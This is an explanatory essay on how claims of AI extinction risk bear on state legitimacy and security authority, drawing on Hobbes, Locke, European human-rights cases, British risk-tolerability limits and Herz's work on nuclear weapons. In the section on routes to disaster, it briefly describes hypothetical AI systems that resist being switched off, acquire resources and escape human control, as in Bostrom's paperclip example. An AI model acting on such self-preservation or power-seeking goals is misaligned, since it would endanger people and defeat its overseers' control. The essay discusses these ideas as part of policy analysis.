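# AI existential-risk claims, state legitimacy and security authority

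## The claims, and what legitimacy and authority mean

Claims of existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) are claims that advanced AI systems could kill every human being or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Scientists, heads of AI companies and elected politicians have made them in public since 2023. Besides engineering, the claims bear on an old problem in political theory, because states commonly justify their rule by the safety they provide. If the claims are right, a government that lets the technology develop unchecked may be failing to provide the safety it most often cites to justify its rule. Even if they are wrong, a government that believes them, or benefits when others do, may take on powers that citizens would otherwise refuse to grant it.

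### What people claim

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail" its potential. He classed a world war fought with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years, as endurable rather than existential because humanity could eventually recover, though he added that an endurable risk need not be an acceptable one. Writers on AI mostly use the term more narrowly, for a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential.

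The best-known public version of the claim is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, released on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit. Its signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune (2023) counted over 300 signatories that day. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award in computing, signed, as did the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Other signatories included Bill Gates, the US congressman Ted Lieu, professors at Chinese universities and a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders did not sign.

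The sentence does not include a probability, a date, an account of how extinction would happen, or who should act to prevent it. This probably helps explain why such a mixed group could sign it. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war is about priority, so a signatory could agree with it while thinking extinction by AI far less likely than another pandemic. The comparison is also political, because states already have agencies, budgets and special powers for dealing with pandemics and nuclear war. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, used the nuclear parallel in the press release, arguing that the world had cooperated successfully to reduce the risk of nuclear war and that AI called for the same level of effort.

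The word "risk" hides disagreements. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes at least four uses of the word: an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, and its probability multiplied by the harm it would do. Two people who agree that AI carries a risk of extinction would want very different things from a government if one puts the chance at one in ten and the other at one in a million.

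### Three routes to disaster

In a loss of control, an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend, and people cannot stop it. In misuse, people deliberately use AI to do harm, for example to help build a biological weapon. In gradual erosion, many smaller harms weaken a society until it collapses under a shock it would once have survived. The governments that met at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023 distinguished the first two in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023), which refers to "unintended issues of control" and "intentional misuse".

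Kasirzadeh, who also signed the 2023 statement, sorts AI existential risks into two types. The first, decisive risk, is the risk of an abrupt, large-scale event that ends humanity or causes an unrecoverable decline. The usual argument for it is about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every domain, and rests on two theses. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that a system of any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, so great intelligence would not guarantee good aims. The instrumental convergence thesis is the claim that very different final goals call for similar intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. Bostrom's well-known thought experiment combines the two. A superintelligence told to make paperclips kills people, without malice, because they might switch it off and because their bodies contain usable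 material.

Accumulative risk comes from AI-driven disruptions, each too small to threaten humanity, that accumulate, interact and weaken the resilience of markets, democratic institutions and social trust. A further shock then sets off failures that spread from one system to the next, leading to an "unrecoverable collapse". Kasirzadeh's list of contributing harms includes disinformation, cyber attacks, mass surveillance and the loss of trust in ruling institutions. Misuse can fall under either type, since a single engineered plague would be decisive, while a decade of cyber attacks might only contribute to accumulative risk.

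The accumulative hypothesis is harder to test than the decisive one, because nearly any harm from AI can count towards it and Kasirzadeh leaves open where the critical thresholds lie. But it complicates the idea of the state as protector. Public institutions are among the things that erode, and the state can cause some of that erosion itself. A government that used AI-powered surveillance of its citizens to guard against a runaway system might lower the decisive risk but raise the accumulative one.

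### Two senses of legitimacy

Suppose a man in a fluorescent jacket waves cars into a field beside a music festival and charges each driver ten pounds. The drivers pay because they think he is a member of staff. Surveying them would not establish whether the landowner has given him permission.

The same two issues arise with governments. Normative legitimacy, like the landowner's permission, is a government's actual right to rule, whether or not people believe it has one. Perceived legitimacy, like the drivers' opinion, is the belief among the governed that a government has that right. Philosophers mostly study normative legitimacy and disagree about where it comes from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) recounts that John Locke traced it to consent and Jean-Jacques Rousseau to the democratic justification of the laws, while Thomas Hobbes held that a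 sovereign's authority is legitimate as long as it keeps the citizens safe.

The classic account of perceived legitimacy comes from the German sociologist Max Weber, who held that every system of authority rests on people's belief that it is legitimate. They may believe this because the system is long established, because they have faith in a leader, or because they trust that it is lawful. Weber thought such belief was important because it makes people's conduct more stable than self-interest or habit does.

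Millions may believe in a regime that has no right to rule, or distrust a government that has one. Some theorists still link the right to rule to people's beliefs. David Beetham argued that power is legitimate when people can justify it in terms of their own beliefs, not merely when they accept it. Bernard Williams proposed a "basic legitimation demand", under which a state must provide security, stability and the conditions for cooperation, and be able to justify how it does so. For Williams, keeping people alive is therefore necessary for legitimacy but not sufficient. This matters for AI because the measures that might keep people alive could be harsh.

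### Power, authority and security authority

Power is the ability to get people to do things. Authority is the right to direct them, and where it exists, the directive itself gives people a reason to act. The philosopher Joseph Raz used the example of a teacher who sets homework and expects her pupils to do it because she has set it. A bully who threatens a smaller child into doing the bully's homework has power over the child but no authority.

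Authority also has a factual sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) counts a state as a *de facto* authority if it keeps public order and people generally obey it because many of them think it has the right to rule. The entry also separates theoretical authority, which gives people reasons to believe something, as a doctor's diagnosis does, from practical authority, which gives them reasons to act, as a speed limit does. The signatories of the 2023 statement had theoretical authority to the extent that they were experts. Their judgment gave other people some reason to believe that the danger was real, but it placed nobody under a duty. Only bodies with practical authority, such as legislatures, could turn the warning into binding rules. A company head's theoretical authority is also open to doubt because the company has a stake in what people believe.

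Security authority is the recognised power to say what threatens a community and to order measures against it. A lifeguard, for example, can decide that the current has become dangerous and order swimmers out of the water. A bather who shouts "shark" may empty the water just as fast, but he cannot forbid anyone to go back in. The lifeguard's authority covers only the water, and only while it is dangerous, so it does not allow her to search people's bags. Because security authority consists in recognition, a body can hold it without deserving it, and an expert who deserves a hearing can lack it.

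### How governments took up the claim

The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May 2023, six days before the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement. Their joint statement, the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), mentioned risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". That November, at the Bletchley summit, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a milder declaration. The text, published by the UK Government, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but did not use the word "extinction". Alarm in the US Congress peaked much later, in September 2026, when a researcher named Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI might kill everyone before the decade was out. A colleague, Evan Hubinger, publicly put the chance of that happening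 within ten years above 10 per cent, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic研究员警告“AI灭绝人类”后，美议员呼吁政府拿出行动* (2026). Growing numbers of lawmakers then called for new rules, according to BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026), while Pentagon officials dismissed the warnings, according to The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026). On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence, and by December Sanders was calling AI a "national emergency" on the Senate floor, according to Giella's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026).

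### Four questions that speakers run together

Politicians who take up the claim tend to move quickly from the danger to the state's role in meeting it. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, did so within a few minutes. He quoted the extinction statement, acknowledged that some experts thought the worst would never happen, and concluded that leaders had a responsibility to act anyway. He said that companies should not assess their own work and that "only nation states have the power and legitimacy to keep their people safe". He then announced a new state institute to test AI models and said he would not rush to regulate. In this passage he answers four separate questions, and a listener could accept some of his answers and reject others.

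Whether AI poses an existential risk is a question of fact about what AI systems can do, what they will be able to do, and whether people can control them. The motives of those who make the claim do not settle the question, because a company head may gain from saying that his product could end the world and still be right.

Even if true, the claim obliges the state to act only if the state owes its people protection from dangers of this kind, the danger is likely or grave enough to trigger that duty, and the state can do something that would help. Sunak thought the duty held even though the risk was uncertain and unlikely, because the consequences would be so serious. 凤凰网 reported that President Trump, asked in September 2026 about the warnings from Anthropic's researchers, said he was worried about losing the AI race, not about extinction. An official who fully accepted the danger might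 still reach a similar position if he thought a rival would build the same systems anyway and with less care.

A duty to protect does not entitle the state to every power that would help it protect people. Parents must keep their children safe, but they may not search the neighbours' house to do so. Sunak's government chose testing by agreement with the companies, and he asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something not yet fully understood. The Sanders–Casar bill goes much further. According to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026), it would permanently prohibit any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause the most advanced development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and require federal approval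 before deployment. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, a penalty that Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026) likened to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Three years of rapid progress in AI explain some of the difference between the two responses. The rest is disagreement about how far a state may coerce people to prevent a harm that has not happened.

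Claiming that AI threatens human survival can change who holds power, whether or not the claim is true. Security scholars use "securitisation" for the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) apply that idea to existential risk in general. They argue that whoever speaks for "humanity" also gets to define it and choose the means of saving it, which could lead to rule by "a global security elite" whose own interests pass for everyone's. They present this as a danger to watch for and give no case in which AI claims had already produced such an elite.

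The British events of 2023 show a smaller shift, in more than one direction. Three company heads issued a joint statement with a prime minister. The state acquired a testing institute, and Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, announced an agreement with companies to test new models before release. That access depended on the companies' consent, so the government could examine the models but gained no power to stop them. Someone would have held power even if nobody had raised the alarm. Before these changes, as Sunak observed, only the companies that built new AI models had been testing their safety.

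## Does a state that fails to guard against extinction lose its claim to obedience?

Sunak claimed that only nation states can keep their people safe. A critic can use that claim against any government that lets companies build something that might kill everyone. Patel comes close to doing so in *The Algorithm and the Republic*, an opinion piece for the Rainey Center, a US policy organisation. Patel argues that those who govern owe a duty of care to those they govern, so when a power like AI arises, a legitimate government acts instead of waiting to see what happens.

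The protection argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A state's claim to obedience depends on its protecting its people's lives.
2. Advanced AI seriously endangers those lives.
3. The state could reduce the danger.
4. So a state that does not try to reduce it weakens its claim to obedience.

The argument concerns normative rather than perceived legitimacy. Its conclusion is fairly modest, since it does not apply to a state that tries hard to guard against extinction but fails, and a weakened claim to obedience may still be strong.

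The danger itself is in dispute. Hubinger estimates the risk at more than 10 per cent within a decade. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at AI conferences, most of them academics with no company ties. Over half gave at least a 10 per cent chance to human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The political scientist David Karpf, in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (2026), accepts that the industry's insiders are sincere but denies that their sincerity gives anyone else a reason to agree. How much weight a state should give such estimates is a separate problem.

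There is better evidence that states can do something. *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline in June 2026, and that Mythos returned in a limited form once it had additional safeguards. The White House also set up a voluntary scheme that can give the government up to 30 days of early access to new models. The United States had no mandatory national framework, but it was taking some action, so a critic who applies the protection argument to it has to say how much protection is enough.

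### Hobbes on protection and obedience

The first premise comes from Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan*, published in 1651, after the English Civil War. In chapter 17, in *The Second Part*, Hobbes argues that people who love liberty accept a ruler because they want to stay alive. Without a common power to frighten everyone into keeping their promises, each person has to rely on his own strength against all the others. People escape this situation by agreeing with one another to give the right to govern themselves to one man or one assembly, who will use their combined strength for peace and defence.

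In chapter 21 of *Leviathan*, "Of the Liberty of Subjects", Hobbes writes that "the end of obedience is protection", using "end" to mean purpose. Subjects owe obedience only as long as the sovereign has the power to protect them, because no agreement can remove a person's right to defend himself when nobody else can protect him. A man captured in war may therefore accept the enemy as his new sovereign in return for his life.

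Hobbes's condition supports the protection argument less than it appears to, because it concerns the sovereign's power, not the sovereign's effort. A government that could restrain dangerous AI but neglects to do so still has the power to protect its subjects, so on Hobbes's account they still have to obey. The premise that the state could reduce the danger therefore counts in the negligent sovereign's favour. Obedience would lapse only when the state had lost the ability to protect anyone, for instance because a hostile superintelligence was already beyond its control, and by then few people would be asking whether they had to obey. John Herz and Elaine Scarry argued that nuclear weapons had already put the state's side of the bargain in doubt.

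Hobbes also denied that subjects could declare the bargain broken. In chapter 18 he argued that subjects make their covenant with each other and not with the sovereign, so the sovereign has no covenant to break and subjects cannot free themselves by "any pretence of forfeiture". If some subjects alleged a breach and the sovereign denied it, no judge could decide between them, and they would be back to fighting. He made the sovereign the judge of what threatens the peace and how to respond. If a Hobbesian government considered AI harmless, its judgment would settle the question for its subjects.

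Failing to guard against extinction would still be wrong on Hobbes's account, because chapter 30 of *Leviathan* says the sovereign is given power to secure the people's safety. But a sovereign who wrongs his subjects answers to God for it. Hobbes's example is King David, who injured God but not Uriah when he had the innocent Uriah killed.

So the protection argument rests on Hobbes's account of what government is for, but its remedy has to come from elsewhere. John Locke provides one. He treated government as a trust, held that the people may judge whether their trustees have betrayed it, and argued that a government dissolves when its chief executive neglects and abandons his charge. Locke had in mind a ruler who stopped enforcing the laws altogether. The protection argument therefore depends partly on whether neglecting a single danger, however large, is comparable.

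### Consent, votes and justice

Even Hobbes did not think protection was enough. In *Of the Liberty of Subjects* he insisted that every obligation a person has arises "from some act of his own". If a neighbour patrols your street every night without asking you and the burglaries stop, you may be grateful, but he has no right to order you to stay indoors after ten. If legitimacy comes from consent, protection matters because it is among the things people would ask for before they agreed to obey. It is hard to imagine anyone agreeing to a state that would stand by while they died. But the terms of this agreement are vague, because few citizens have ever expressly agreed to anything. People who knowingly accept some danger in return for new medicines and higher incomes could also object if the state refused to let them.

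Theories that base legitimacy on democratic procedure are harder to reconcile with the first premise. If laws bind citizens because everybody had an equal say in making them, a legislature could hear the evidence on AI, vote narrowly to let development continue, and keep its full claim to obedience, even from those who thought the decision suicidal. The United States may soon provide an example. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expected members of the incoming Congress to push for heavy regulation of AI, and noted that any bill would have to survive the veto of a president who prefers light regulation. A strict proceduralist could accept that a lawful veto might be a terrible mistake but would not see it as a loss of legitimacy, unless officials had concealed what they knew about the danger.

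The losers of an ordinary vote accept the result partly because they can campaign to reverse it next time. Extinction would make that impossible, so valuing democratic procedure is itself a reason to treat irreversible dangers differently from a bad budget.

Theories based on justice fit the first premise better. On these views, a state deserves obedience to the extent that its institutions are just, and protecting people's basic rights, including the right to life, is a large part of that. It also matters who bears the danger, because a few companies and their investors stand to make most of the money while everybody carries the risk. But protection is one requirement among several, so a government that kept everyone alive by imprisoning its critics would fail on other grounds.

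Most of these theories are compatible with the premise that a state's serious neglect of its people's lives counts against its claim to obedience, although a strict proceduralist may resist it. The protection argument needs only this premise, not the stronger claim that protection is the sole basis of legitimacy, which none of these theories supports.

### Whether courts recognise the duty

European judges have derived a legal duty to protect life from Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, and the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 2 of the Convention* (2025) collects the case law. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), a teacher obsessed with a pupil shot the boy and killed his father, after months of worrying behaviour that the police knew about. The Court held that a state breaches Article 2 if its authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a real and immediate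 risk to the life of an identified person from a criminal and failed to take reasonable steps within their powers. The Osman family lost on that point because the police did not have enough grounds to recognise such a risk. The test fits AI poorly because a possible catastrophe some years away, threatening all of humanity, is neither immediate nor a threat to an identified person.

Maşallah Öneryıldız's case is closer. He lived in a slum beside a rubbish tip in Istanbul. According to Quimbee's *Öneryildiz v. Turkey*, a 1991 report found that the site broke the regulations and exposed residents to several hazards. In 1993 methane exploded there, causing a landslide of refuse that killed 39 people, nine of them from his family. The Court found against Turkey in 2004. According to e-lawresources' *Oneryildiz v Turkey*, it held that the duty to safeguard life covers inherently dangerous industrial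 activities, and that the state's primary duty is to set up laws and administration that effectively deter threats to life. Xenos's *Asserting the Right to Life (Article 2, ECHR)* treats the case as the first successful right-to-life claim before the Court over industrial hazards.

A lawyer could try to apply that reasoning to AI laboratories, and the companies' own warnings would help. The law professor Zephyr Teachout has already used those warnings in a similar way in American law, writing in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026) that AI companies have been announcing that they are on track to build "illegally dangerous products". The comparison has a weakness, though. The officials in Istanbul had a report about a particular rubbish tip, and everyone understands how methane explodes, whereas nobody can point to a particular AI system and explain how it will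 kill people.

Climate change is more like AI in being global, gradual and partly in the future. The main precedent is the European Court of Human Rights' *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), a case brought by an association of older Swiss women and four individuals. International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (European Court of Human Rights, 2024)* describes the ruling as the first by an international court against a state on human rights grounds for insufficient climate action. The Court found a breach of the right to respect for private and family life and of the right of access to a court, and did not decide the case under the right to life. It allowed the association to sue but not the four individuals, who, according to Lexxion's *Climate Litigation Brief #1/2024* (2024), had not shown that their own situation put them in "real and imminent" danger.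 The judges could draw on decades of climate science and on targets that Switzerland had set itself and missed, but a court hearing an AI case today would have no equivalent of either.

In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the US Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the Due Process Clause restrains what government does to people but does not oblige it to protect them from each other. County social workers had received repeated reports that a man was beating his young son, and had recorded their suspicions without removing the boy. The father then beat the four-year-old so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. The Court ruled that the county had not violated the Constitution. A duty to protect can arise when the state holds someone in custody, and some lower courts have also recognized one when officials themselves created the danger. This second exception might matter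 if the federal government commissioned a dangerous AI system of its own. Outside these exceptions, the majority left it to voters and legislatures to decide how much protection the state should provide.

A court ruling that the state has a duty to protect people does not establish the protection argument's conclusion either. When Turkey and Switzerland lost their cases, the judges ordered compensation or told the government to correct the failure. Nobody inferred that Turks or the Swiss could stop obeying the law. Courts can enforce the duty while leaving the state's authority in place.

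### Rubenstein's argument about the American states

US federal courts will rarely enforce such a duty, so people there who want protection mostly make a moral or political case. Rubenstein (2026) argues in *The Myth of Inevitability* (Just Security, November) that unless Congress acts on AI, US states have a political opening and "a moral duty" to protect their citizens' safety and well-being. The site *Call for State Regulation of AI* quotes David Rubenstein arguing that American federalism, because it is decentralised, is more resilient to institutional failure and to regulatory capture, in which an industry controls its own regulators.

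On this view, when one government fails to protect people, the duty falls to another that also has authority over them. Citizens keep obeying the law, but some of it comes from a different legislature. The Gulf Today opinion piece *AI needs rules and states can't be forced to wait* (2026) similarly describes US states protecting their constituents while Congress "has twiddled its thumbs", though its examples are fraud, layoffs and unsafe chatbots, not extinction.

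Some US states had already started to act on AI risks. Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025) reported that, from 2026, California would require major developers to explain how they plan to mitigate catastrophic risks. It also said that the Senate had voted 99 to 1 against an attempt to block state AI laws, and that President Trump later asked Congress to try again. According to CBS News' *Can states try to regulate AI technology?* (2026), Florida's attorney general wanted to stop OpenAI from developing its products until a court determined that they were safe.

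*Congress Should Lead On AI Policy, Not The States* (Frazier and Thierer 2026) takes the opposing view. In *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority*, Frazier worries that the unsettled division of responsibility between Washington and the states is itself putting America's lead in AI at risk. Rubenstein's duty also has a practical limit where extinction is concerned. If a duty to protect depends on the ability to protect, it falls heavily on California, which is home to several of the major AI companies, and hardly at all on Wyoming.

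A government's duty to its people can also be a reason to promote AI. *Following Trump Executive Order on AI Congress Must Act*, an article on the technology policy site Tech Policy Press, starts from a government's old obligation to serve the general welfare and concludes that it should promote the adoption of AI. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases could argue that delaying it would also cause deaths. A duty to protect life therefore doesn't determine what a government should do until someone compares the dangers of AI with the dangers of delay.

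### How much risk a state already tolerates

States allow many deaths that they could prevent, and an opponent of the protection argument can ask why AI should be different. When British regulators reviewed such risks around 1990, traffic was killing more than 5,000 people a year in Britain, yet few people, if any, thought the government had forfeited its authority by keeping the roads open.

The answer depends partly on the size of the risk. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates dangerous workplaces, had to decide how much danger a nuclear power station may impose on the people around it. *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992) defines tolerating a risk as living with it for the sake of some benefit, in the confidence that someone is controlling it properly. In the most dangerous ordinary jobs, about 1 worker in 1,000 died each year,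 and HSE took that as the highest risk any large group of workers should face. It set the limit for the public ten times lower, at a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000 from any large industrial plant, which is about the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. For new nuclear stations it adopted a stricter benchmark of 1 in 100,000.

Operators whose risk is below the limit must still reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable. Above the limit, they must act "almost irrespective of cost", according to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major chemical sites.

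To compare this limit with estimates about AI, both have to cover the same period. If the yearly risk is *p*, the chance of dying at some point in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 over twenty years, that comes to about 0.2 per cent. Now assume that AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone within twenty years. Working backwards, the yearly risk is 1 − 0.9^(1/20), which is about 0.53 per cent, or 1 in 190. That is some fifty times HSE's limit for the public. Other assumptions give other answers:

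| Assumed chance that AI kills everyone | Period | Yearly risk to each person | Compared with the 1 in 10,000 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 years | 1 in 95 | about 105 times |
| 10% | 20 years | 1 in 190 | about 53 times |
| 10% | 100 years | 1 in 950 | about 11 times |
| 1% | 20 years | 1 in 1,990 | about 5 times |
| 0.2% | 20 years | 1 in 10,000 | equal |
| 0.1% | 20 years | 1 in 20,000 | half |

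A minister who believed the 10 per cent figure could not defend inaction by saying that the state tolerates risks all the time, because it does not knowingly tolerate risks of this size when an industry imposes them on the public. The defence would also fail at a much lower estimate, since any chance above roughly 1 in 500 over twenty years exceeds the limit.

The calculation assumes a great deal. Engineers can estimate the risk from a reactor partly from the failure rates of its pumps and valves, but the 10 per cent figure for superintelligence has no comparable record behind it. The calculation also spreads the danger evenly over the years, although the danger would probably rise as systems became more capable. It treats the whole 10 per cent as a risk of death, but the survey that Alexander cites also counted permanent disempowerment, which people might survive. Finally, it applies a limit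 for a single plant to an entire technology, and that technology might lower some of the other risks people face.

HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) calls its numerical limits guidelines and says they "rarely bite", because public concern usually decides the matter first. However, a limit on each person's risk takes no account of how many people would die together. The same document proposes treating the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if it is likely more than once in 5,000 years. The assumed AI catastrophe is about 26 times likelier than that threshold and would kill more than a million times as many people in Britain alone.

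The limit is also a political judgement. HSE wrote that weighing the benefits of nuclear power against its risks was a matter for Parliament and the public, and the *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) recommended that the government, not individual regulators, define the national standard for tolerable risk. A parliament could openly decide to accept a higher risk from AI than from a chemical works, and a state that had done so would have a stronger defence than one that had never considered the question.

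### One country cannot remove the danger alone

Americans might be no safer if the United States stopped building advanced AI while China continued. Scribner describes the same problem among companies as a prisoner's dilemma, in which all would benefit if all slowed down, but a company that pauses alone risks falling behind. A government might therefore reply to the protection argument that nobody can blame it for failing to do the impossible.

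But the premise is only that the state could reduce the danger. Switzerland, whose emissions are a tiny share of the world's, tried a version of this defence in the KlimaSeniorinnen case, and the Court rejected it. The judges held that each state has to do its own part, and that it is enough if reasonable measures would have had a real prospect of mitigating the harm.

One state's efforts may achieve less against AI than against climate change, which weakens the analogy. Every tonne of carbon dioxide that Switzerland does not emit reduces warming slightly, whatever other countries do. Guarding against a runaway AI may be more like maintaining a dyke, where each farmer looks after one stretch and the sea comes in if any one of them is careless. Repairing a farmer's own stretch is necessary, but most of the remaining work is getting the neighbours to repair theirs. For a state, that means negotiating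 limits and finding ways to check that others observe them. Hobbes would have expected this to be difficult, because he thought that states live in perpetual war, with no common power over them, and that promises are only words without a sword to enforce them.

The defence is also stronger for some governments than for others. Several of the leading developers are American companies, so the US government bears much of the responsibility for guarding against the risk. Scribner reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported a call in July 2026 for governments to create a coordinated framework for slowing risky jumps in capability. A government that never attempted such an agreement could hardly claim that agreement was impossible.

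### Disobedience and liberty

A state that neglects the risk of extinction from AI still runs courts, catches murderers and treats the sick, and each of these gives citizens some reason to obey it. Similarly, a city that neglects fire safety in its tower blocks can still fine people for speeding. Defenders of the protection argument can answer that extinction is different because it would end all the other protections too. But until it happens, people continue to receive those protections and would lose them if the state's authority collapsed.

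General disobedience would also defeat its own purpose. Hobbes denied subjects the liberty to resist the sovereign on someone else's behalf because resistance removes "the means of protecting us". A government whose citizens had stopped paying taxes would struggle to inspect data centres. The argument therefore supports voting a government out, suing it or campaigning against it much more strongly than it supports ignoring its laws.

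There may be exceptions where the law itself adds to the danger. A state might conscript an engineer to work on a system she believes will kill everyone, or forbid her to reveal that it has failed a safety test. Hobbes held that a subject may refuse a dangerous order unless the refusal frustrates the purpose for which the sovereign exists. The engineer could argue that her refusal serves that purpose, but the sovereign would disagree, and Hobbes gives the sovereign the final decision.

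That power to decide makes the protection argument dangerous to liberty. In chapter 18 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes reasoned that whoever has a right to the end has a right to the means. Since the sovereign must keep the peace, he may also decide which opinions threaten it, who may address large crowds, and who examines books before publication. A government that accepted a duty to prevent extinction could use the same reasoning to silence people who deny the danger, or those who cause panic by insisting on it.

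The European cases contain a narrower version of the duty. In *Osman*, the Court said that the police must respect due process and the other legal limits on their powers even when protecting life. In *Öneryıldız*, the state had a duty to regulate the people running a dangerous site, which is very different from monitoring the people who lived beside it. As long as building the most advanced AI requires enormous data centres, a state can apply the same approach by inspecting a handful of companies. If the dangerous systems could run on ordinary computers, inspecting companies would no longer be enough, and the state would have to choose between watching its citizens very closely and leaving them exposed to the danger.

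## What nuclear weapons did to the state's promise of protection

Hobbes argued that subjects stop owing the state obedience once it can no longer protect them. Some writers on nuclear weapons think states lost this ability in the mid-twentieth century, when an enemy became able to destroy a city in minutes and no government could be sure of preventing it. Yet citizens kept paying their taxes, and the governments that owned the weapons gained powers they had never held in peacetime. Anyone who expects AI to undermine the state therefore has to explain why nuclear weapons did not.

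### Herz and the hard shell

The political scientist John Herz gave the argument its best-known form in *Rise and Demise of the Territorial State* (1957). He thought that in the long run people accept whichever authority can protect them. A medieval lord's castle provided that protection until gunpowder made its walls useless. Herz quotes the Italian poet Ariosto, who cursed the gun as a device invented "to ruin all the race of human kind", and remarks that the lines resemble the despair of his own time.

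Protection then passed to larger units, which could keep an enemy at a distance with armies and fortified frontiers. *John H. Herz* (Stirk 2005) explains that Herz called this defence the state's "hard shell" and thought that sovereignty depended on it. He took the idea from the philosopher Leibniz, for whom a sovereign was a ruler who could force his subjects to obey and could himself be forced only by war. On this view, a ruler who had to accept someone else's garrison was not sovereign. The League of Nations still applied a version of this test after the First World War, when it refused to admit Liechtenstein because it was too small to defend itself.

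The shell protected people because an invader had to beat the army at the border before reaching the towns behind it. Herz thought several developments had weakened it before 1945. A blockade could starve a country without crossing its frontier, a hostile ideology could win over its citizens, and aircraft could fly over its army. Benjamin Franklin had foreseen attack from the air in 1783. After watching a balloon rise over Paris, he asked which prince could afford to guard his whole country against ten thousand men descending from the clouds.

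Nuclear weapons removed the protection that states could still offer. An air force that shot down 95 of every 100 bombers would have protected its cities fairly well in 1940, but if the other five carry hydrogen bombs, the country may lose five cities. "With impermeability gone", Herz concluded, "insecurity is all pervading". In a 1959 book, he compared the potential victims of nuclear war with those of the Nazi death camps. People had traditionally excused killing in war on condition that the victims had some chance of surviving by fighting back or taking cover, and neither group had that chance.

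Herz (1968) retracted several of his earlier claims in *The Territorial State Revisited*. According to Stirk, he now considered the 1957 essay somewhat rash and saw signs of a "new territoriality", partly because intercontinental missiles had made foreign bases less important. The superpowers had stationed troops on their allies' land, which by Leibniz's test left those allies less than sovereign, and a superpower that could fire its missiles from home had less need for troops there.

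Replacing the bases with missiles helps to restore a state's independence but does nothing for its citizens' safety, because the missiles could reach any city on earth. Herz was not confident even about independence. He feared that the new territoriality was coming too late, and he expected the alternative to be "genuine, raw chaos", not world government. In 1968 he mainly withdrew his prediction that the territorial state was on its way out. The missiles gave him no reason to withdraw his claim that it could not shield people from a nuclear attack.

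### Whether deterrence counts as protection

Governments that could not stop a nuclear attack turned to deterrence, threatening retaliation so severe that nobody would launch one. Whether this protects their citizens depends on whether adversaries believe the threat and act rationally, and on whether the government ever mistakes something harmless for an attack.

In a long footnote to *Rise and Demise of the Territorial State*, Herz pointed out that under nuclear deterrence each side has to allow for the other's irrationality, then for the other's allowance for its own, and so on without end, until no sane calculation is possible. Van Munster and Sylvest (2013) report in *Beyond Deterrence* that he still accepted in the late 1950s that deterrence had so far succeeded. But he believed it could work only if governments limited the threat of nuclear retaliation to nuclear attacks.

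Deudney returned to the subject after the Cold War in *Nuclear Weapons and the Waning of the Real-State* (1995). The "real-state" is the state as realists in international relations see it, an armed body whose main purpose is security. Other contributors to the same issue of *Dædalus*, *What Future for the State?*, linked the decline of the nation-state to the rise of business and the loss of economic power. In *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security* (2024), Deudney describes and sympathises with a school of thought that considers nuclear weapons a fundamental challenge to the state as a provider of security.

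Two of its arguments are newer than Herz's essay. In the 1980s, atmospheric scientists calculated that soot from burning cities would chill the continents for several years and devastate food production. If so, a country that launched a large attack could destroy itself even if nobody fired back, so its citizens also need protection from their own country's arsenal. Records uncovered in recent decades also show that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 came much closer to nuclear use than people had realised, and Deudney attributes the escape largely to luck.

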